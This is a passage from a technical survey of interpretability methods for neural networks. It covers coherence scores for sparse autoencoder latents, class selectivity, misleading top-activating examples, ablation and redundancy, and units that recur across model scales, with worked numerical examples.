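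Heap and colleagues note that their result casts doubt on average interpretability scores but does not prove that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also mention two studies with different results. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that such scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. A study of models trained on chess games found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or tied to single inputs.

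### Scoring coherence without labels

A latent may respond to one coherent feature that no dataset labels, so some researchers measure whether the inputs that activate it resemble one another. MonoScore, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for images. It first rescales a latent's activations to run from 0 to 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate image model, then

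MonoScore = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ ÷ Σ ãₙãₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of images. Suppose two pictures of polar bears have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to a picture of a car. A latent with activations of 1 on both bears and 0.2 on the car scores 0.73. If its activation on the car is also 1, the score drops to 0.5.

Rare firing does not raise MonoScore on average. If a latent fires with equal strength on randomly chosen images, its expected score is the average similarity of all image pairs, whether it fires on ten images or 10,000. But scores based on few images vary more, so some rare latents will score highly by chance.

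The average similarity depends heavily on the image model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that it was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3 on the same dataset. A latent that fires at random would therefore appear fairly coherent when measured with CLIP and incoherent when measured with DINOv3.

Filus and Pokuciński proposed latent activation coherence, which needs neither labels nor a separate image model. For two images that activate the same latent, it divides the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one. The latent's score is the average over such pairs. The reasoning is that a latent for wings should often be active together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent for several unrelated things should be active with a more varied set of latents.

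Top-k and BatchTopK SAEs were trained on features from three image models, with k set to 10, 32 or 64. Among the top-k SAEs, the sparsest setting, k = 10, clearly gave the highest coherence. Among the BatchTopK SAEs, coherence was generally lower and varied less with k, so it did not clearly increase with sparsity.

Even the top-k result partly follows from how the score is calculated. If two images activate the same latent and each activates k latents in total, their score is at least 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.053 for k = 10 and 0.008 for k = 64. Chance overlap reduces this difference but does not eliminate it. In a dictionary of 1,500 latents, two images that share one latent and otherwise activate latents at random would score about 0.056 with k = 10 and 0.029 with k = 64. These amounts matter, since one of the BatchTopK SAEs averaged only 0.084. BatchTopK does not fix the number of active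 latents per image, which may be why scores differed less between its settings.

Filus and Pokuciński also trained a simple classifier on the latents, then removed the ones it relied on most for a class. Removing a few latents usually reduced accuracy on that class more when k was small, and the drops also tended to be larger for SAEs with higher average coherence. This suggests that low k concentrates information about a class in fewer latents. But with k = 10, each latent is a tenth of those active on an image, so removing one could reduce accuracy more even if it also responds to other classes.

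Zhang and colleagues used labels to study the same question. They found that the number of latents whose joint activity best identified a class of images or text rose with L0, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. In the sparsest SAEs, a single latent was often best. That may only mean that each latent covered a different part of the class, so requiring two to fire together would miss too many examples. In tests on artificial data, very sparse SAEs often had no latent that fired on every example of a concept, or had the same set of such latents for several concepts. Denser SAEs could more often distinguish concepts by the latents that fired together.

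### Training for coherence

Since lowering L0 promotes coherence only indirectly, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, added it to the training objective:

loss = original loss + λ × (1 − average MonoScore).

MonoScore compares every pair of images, which would normally be too slow to repeat throughout training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the sums over pairs as sums over single images. If hₙ is the image model's output for image n, scaled to length 1, then

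Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ = ½(|Σãₙhₙ|² − Σãₙ²).

The left-hand sum runs over pairs and the others over images. For 65,536 images, this cut the calculation from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds without changing the result.

They trained four types of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, on features from three image models. The next table shows the ImageNet results for one of these models, a vision transformer trained with image labels. Each cell gives the value without MonoLoss, then with it. Class purity is again the share of a latent's activating images that belong to the most common class among them.

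| Type of SAE | MonoScore | Class purity |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.245, 0.646 | 0.152, 0.723 |
| Top-k | 0.238, 0.484 | 0.128, 0.431 |
| JumpReLU | 0.333, 0.600 | 0.287, 0.609 |
| ReLU with activation penalty | 0.371, 0.457 | 0.002, 0.004 |

Before MonoLoss, the ReLU SAE had the highest MonoScore of the four but a class purity of only 0.002. With 1,000 equally large classes, a latent that fires on every image has a purity of 0.001, so this result implies that the SAE's latents fired on a very large number of images. Like the monosemanticity score described earlier, MonoScore gives little weight to weak activations, so a latent can have a high MonoScore without being sparse.

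Class purity rose in all 12 combinations of SAE and image model. This is better evidence than the rise in MonoScore, which the training directly rewarded. The vision transformer in the table had the largest gains, perhaps because its training on labels had already given images of the same class similar features. With features from CLIP, purity in the top-k SAE rose only from 0.159 to 0.251.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues kept k at 64 in the top-k SAEs, so coherence improved without a stricter limit on activity. But the firing rates of individual latents probably changed. At this k, latents fire on an average of 391 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A latent that fires on 391 images can have a purity of at most 50/391, or 0.128, because each class has only 50 images. For the average purity to reach 0.431, at least a third of the latents must fire on fewer than 391 images, while others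 fire on more.

Training for coherence can also make a unit fire less often even without a limit on activity. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary image classifier with and without MonoLoss and compared units that ranked equally high for coherence. In one comparison, the unit trained without MonoLoss fired on 2,837 images, and the unit trained with it fired on 73.

The extra objective usually made the SAE's reconstructions somewhat less accurate, although the change was small for most BatchTopK and top-k SAEs. With features from SigLIP2, the third image model, the objective's strongest setting left nearly 40% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents with a MonoScore of zero. A latent scores zero if it fires on at most one image, so some of the dictionary had probably stopped being useful while the remaining latents became more coherent.

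## What can be read from a unit's activations

Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten equally common classes, one of which is cats. A ReLU unit in its hidden layer fires on 100 of 10,000 test images. Forty of those show cats, and the other 60 are spread about evenly across the other nine classes.

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cats | 40 | 960 |
| 9,000 other images | 60 | 8,940 |

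If the unit has an activation of 1 whenever it fires, its average activation is 0.04 on cats and 0.0067 on everything else. Its selectivity index is therefore 0.71, so a researcher might mistake it for a cat detector.

The unit's preference for cats is real, since cats account for 40 of its 100 firings, and with shuffled labels the most frequent class would typically account for only about 15. A cat is six times as likely to activate the unit as another image is. But the other 60 firings are for images of other classes, and the unit doesn't fire for 96% of the cats. Labeling an image "cat" whenever the unit fires would produce 1,020 errors, compared with 1,000 from never using that label. Knowing whether the unit fired provides only about 0.005 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 3.3.

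The unit might respond to one kind of cat, to something that cats share with other classes, or to several unrelated things. Further labels can help determine which. Suppose that 90 of the 100 images on which the unit fires show stripes, whether on fur, clothes or cushions, and that the whole test set contains 100 striped images. The unit fires on 90% of striped images, and 90% of its firings are on stripes. It is a good stripe detector that fires more often on cats because many of the striped images show cats. The search for stripes has to include images on which the unit does not fire, since these contain any stripes it missed.

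The strength of the activations matters too. In the next table, the unit fires on the same 100 images each time, and only the strength changes.

| Activation on the 40 cats | Activation on the 60 other images | Selectivity index | Cats among the 20 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | about 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the second case, a threshold of 2 would select only cat images but miss 960 other cat images. Someone who looked only at the 20 images with the strongest activations would see only cats in the second case and no cats in the third.

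### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the interpretation can depend on the dataset. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and recorded the 768 numbers that summarize each sentence in its final layer. They treated each number as a unit, although these activations can be negative.

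The Quora sentences that most activated unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set suggests a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations have nothing obvious in common.

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a unit's strongest examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and in 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a unit is more informative about the network than an arbitrary mixture of units. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct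 patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a subject. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the far end holds different subjects in each. When the researchers compared a unit's ten highest activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, the top ten from the two collections combined would all have come from one of them.

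Some units did track more general patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased. It did for 23% to 30% of unit-token pairs within a single dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance. Testing a description on several datasets can therefore separate general patterns from those specific to one dataset.

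The examples that activate a unit most strongly show only the top of its range, even within one dataset. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes a unit in a Llama model that responds mainly to business news. Examples around the middle of its range concern share prices and company earnings, those near the top concern technology companies, and those near the bottom shift towards world news. Looking only at the strongest examples would suggest that the unit responds mainly to the technology industry.

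Automated methods can also describe a unit from only its strongest activations. One method that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses as a baseline stores a latent's 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them to write a description. If the latent fires on a million tokens, all 15 examples come from the top 0.1% of its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that strong examples provide only correlational evidence about what activates a unit.

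Showing people the same strong examples and asking whether a description fits them doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) recommends correlating the description with the unit's activations over all inputs. For the cat unit, the correlation between "shows a cat" and firing is only 0.10. However, this measure can understate how selective a sparse unit is, because a unit that fired on 100 cats and nothing else would score only 0.30.

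A description can also draw on a wider range of evidence. One prompt in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs strongly activating images with weakly activating ones and includes a question about what distinguishes them. Another includes two reconstructions of each image, one with the latent's activation lowered and one with it raised. The second prompt can show what the latent contributes to an image, as well as which images activate it.

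Whether a unit counts as dead also depends on the dataset, because the label only means that the unit was silent on a particular set of inputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested sparse autoencoder latents that a public database listed as dead, using prompts built from tokens related to each latent's effect on the model's output. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from another part of the model.

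### Classes that no single unit identifies

Units that are poor detectors can still identify classes jointly, like the pair that Amjad and colleagues describe. Suppose there are four equally common classes and two units that each output either 0 or 1.

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit fires for two of the four classes, so each has a selectivity index of 0.5 and leaves two possible classes whether it fires or not. Together they identify the class without error. If a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, the output layer can calculate these scores and choose the highest:

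- class 1: a₁ + a₂ − 2
- class 2: a₁ − a₂ − 1
- class 3: a₂ − a₁ − 1
- class 4: −a₁ − a₂

Identifying classes by patterns of active units takes fewer units than assigning one to each class, and the saving grows with the number of classes. Ten on-off units have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 1,000 classes its own. If each unit fires for half of the classes, its class selectivity index is 0.33 and it is active on half of all inputs. The layer is then neither sparse nor selective, but its activations still identify the class.

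A researcher can look for information that units carry jointly by training a simple classifier on the activations of the whole layer. If the classifier succeeds, weighted sums of the activations can extract the information. This doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it, because the classifier may rely on combinations of activations that the network doesn't use.

### Does the network use its selective units?

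Researchers test whether a network depends on a unit by ablating it, which means holding its activation at a fixed value, usually zero, and measuring the drop in performance. Morcos and colleagues did this for every unit in several image classifiers and compared the drop with the unit's selectivity index. In a network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095, so selective units were hardly more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to reduce performance less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information did not predict the drop well either.

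Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet to recognize 365 kinds of scene, then removed a unit in its last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy averages over every class, so with 365 equally common classes, a 73-point drop on one class alone would lower it by only 0.2 points.

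When Zhou and colleagues removed individual units from that layer, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, the largest drop will be fairly high by chance. If removing a unit changed ten answers in each class, for better or worse at random, the worst-affected class would typically lose 4 or 5 points. The effect on youth hostels is much larger. Removing random directions, which is subject to the same bias, also hurt the worst-affected class less than removing units did.

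Removing units with a higher selectivity index tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the most affected class and a smaller drop overall. A classifier given a unit's selectivity score for every scene class picked the most affected class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess. Selective units therefore matter to these networks, but mainly for a few classes. The bed unit shows why the most affected class is a poor name for a unit, since beds appear in several kinds of scene.

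The four-class example helps explain how a less selective unit can matter more. If unit 1 is stuck at zero, class 1 looks like class 3 and class 2 looks like class 4, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. In a layer with one perfect detector for each class, losing one detector lowers accuracy by at most 25 percentage points.

Sparsity also limits the effect of ablation. Setting a ReLU unit to zero changes nothing on inputs where it is already zero. Removing the cat unit can therefore change overall accuracy by at most one percentage point and accuracy on cats by at most four, however strongly the next layer depends on it. Rarely active units often have a high selectivity index, partly by chance, so they can weaken the relationship between selectivity and overall damage. Comparing units with similar firing rates would remove much of this effect.

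The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. A unit that rarely fires normally outputs zero, but the next layer may never have received a zero from a unit that is always on. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero. A sparse unit's average activation is a weak signal that the unit may never produce on a real input.

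### How redundancy hides a unit's role

Suppose two units both detect cats perfectly, and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them. Removing either unit does no harm, but removing both makes the network miss every cat. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units represented some features redundantly, which made the network robust to damage. Training with dropout can encourage this redundancy, because dropout switches off random units and the network benefits from having the same information in several places. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most.

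Removing units in groups partly avoids the problem of redundancy. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that scene. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the scene by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Amjad and colleagues likewise found little benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but some when they removed many. However, the search by Zhou and colleagues tests only whether a small group of units is important for a class, because it chooses units by their effect on accuracy, not their selectivity.

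Switching off a unit entirely can also affect more than one of its roles. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* switched off half of the units in one layer of a GPT-2 model trained to classify encyclopedia entries, choosing those most active for a target class. Accuracy fell by 81 points on that class and by 15 on the others. When the units were switched off only while their activations were in the range typical of the target class, accuracy fell by 78 points on that class and by 1.5 on the others. The range-limited method was less precise in a Llama model. On news topics, it reduced the accuracy loss on the other classes only from 66 points to 48.

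*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* compared activation strength, selectivity and the effect of ablation in small classifiers of digits, Japanese characters and clothing. In the clothing classifier, the units most selective for a class were often not the most active on it, and a third group of units affected the class most when removed. Removing some units improved accuracy on one class. None of the three measures alone was enough to identify the important units.

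Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit at all. Their selectivity penalty, described earlier, tests that directly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That conclusion goes too far for a trained network like the scene classifier, where removing one unit made the network much worse at recognizing bedrooms.

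### Selective units early in training

Selective units may be more useful during training than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the selectivity index in a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four main blocks during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three blocks, but stayed high in the last.

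Removing the most selective units from the first and third blocks did more damage early in training than later. In the second block, the trend was less clear. But throughout training, removing randomly chosen units from these three blocks did more damage than removing the most selective ones. The opposite was true in the last block, close to the output.

Ranadive and colleagues then strongly penalized class selectivity in the first three blocks. When they did this from the start of training, accuracy was much lower throughout. When they waited until after the first epoch, the network did about as well as one with no penalty. When they removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. They suggest that selective units provide crude shortcuts while the network's early and late layers still behave alike, and that the selective units in a trained network's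 early layers are left over from that period.

The timing result is strong, but its explanation is less certain. With 1,000 classes, a network that assigns every class equal probability has a cross-entropy of 6.9. At the penalty strength used in the experiment, an average selectivity index of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss. A term that large could disrupt early learning for reasons other than reduced selectivity. A weak penalty from the start made little difference, and strongly rewarding selectivity in the first epochs was also harmful. Even so, the experiment shows that a unit's activations at the end of training are a poor guide to how much its selectivity mattered earlier.

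### Units that recur across models

Units that respond in the same way across several independently trained models probably reflect something in the data rather than an accident of one training run. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for such units in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They gave two models the same inputs and paired a unit from one with a unit from the other if each was the other's closest match by correlation.

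Larger models had more recurring units, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of recurring units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the total gives 1.4 to 1.6 times as many recurring units. The pattern disappeared in untrained models and when the researchers scrambled the inputs to one of the models, so the matching method did not create it.

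Recurring units also became more selective as models grew, while the rest did not. Dravid and colleagues measured this with methods other than the selectivity index. For language models, they compared each unit's outgoing weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary, then calculated the kurtosis of the similarities. High kurtosis means that the unit mainly affects the probability of a few tokens, but it doesn't show what activates the unit. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that activated a unit most shared one coherent feature. This test has the usual weaknesses of relying on the strongest examples.

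They explain the trend as competition for a limited number of units. Let s be the strength of a feature's signal in the unit that represents it best, divided by the strength of everything else in that unit. They assume that the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and that the sum of s over all features can grow only in proportion to the number of units. If making a feature clearer has diminishing returns, the best allocation is

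s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest.

With β = 2, a network with four times as many units has a cutoff about twice as far down the ranking. If the cutoff moves from 100 to 200, s for the tenth most important feature rises from 99 to 399, but the feature ranked 300th still has no unit in which it stands out. The clearest units therefore become clearer while a growing number of other features still share units. Under this model, the exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 1.4 and 2.

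Dravid and colleagues also tested one recurring unit as a filter for computer code. They chose a unit in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript in a general collection of text, and a non-recurring unit that did the same. They used each unit to rank functions in several programming languages from a different collection, and kept the highest-ranked functions until they had as many tokens as that collection's JavaScript.

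| Selection method | F1 score for JavaScript | Perplexity on new JavaScript after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-recurring unit | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Recurring unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A GPT-2 model trained further on the recurring unit's selection did almost as well as one trained on all the real JavaScript. Both units had looked like JavaScript units in the first collection, but only one separated JavaScript from other code in the second, since the other also fired on related languages and on web code in general.

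This is much closer to a true detector than AlexNet's butterfly unit. But JavaScript functions average about 280 tokens, so a score for a whole function can combine many activations. The test also used the known amount of JavaScript to decide how many functions to select. Because the F1 score depends only on how the functions are ranked, a unit that was active on every function, but most active on JavaScript, would have the same score. The result is therefore evidence of selectivity but not of sparsity.

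### Measurements to report together

No single score, including the separability score for sparse autoencoder latents, can replace the measurements in the table below. The first four need only one pass through a labelled test set, and they would be enough to rule out the label "cat detector" for the cat unit. The others take more work but are necessary for claims about what a unit represents or what the network uses.

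| Measurement | Inference it allows |
|---|---|
| Firing rate, with the threshold and number of inputs | How often the unit is active and, for a ReLU unit with a threshold of zero, the most that setting it to zero can change accuracy |
| Firing rates inside and outside the favoured class | How much of the class the unit catches and, for any mix of classes, what share of its firings belong to that class |
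| Selectivity index, with a shuffled-label baseline | Whether the unit prefers a class by more than chance |
| Distribution of activations for each class | Whether a different threshold would separate the class better |
| Population sparseness, with counts of dead and always-on units | Whether few units are active on each input, and whether units that never change account for it |
| Examples from the unit's whole range, including silence, in at least two datasets | Which feature the unit may respond to, and whether the description holds beyond one dataset |
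| Accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the whole layer | Whether the units carry class information jointly |
| Accuracy lost on each class after removing the unit, alone and in a group | Whether the trained network depends on the unit, and for which classes |
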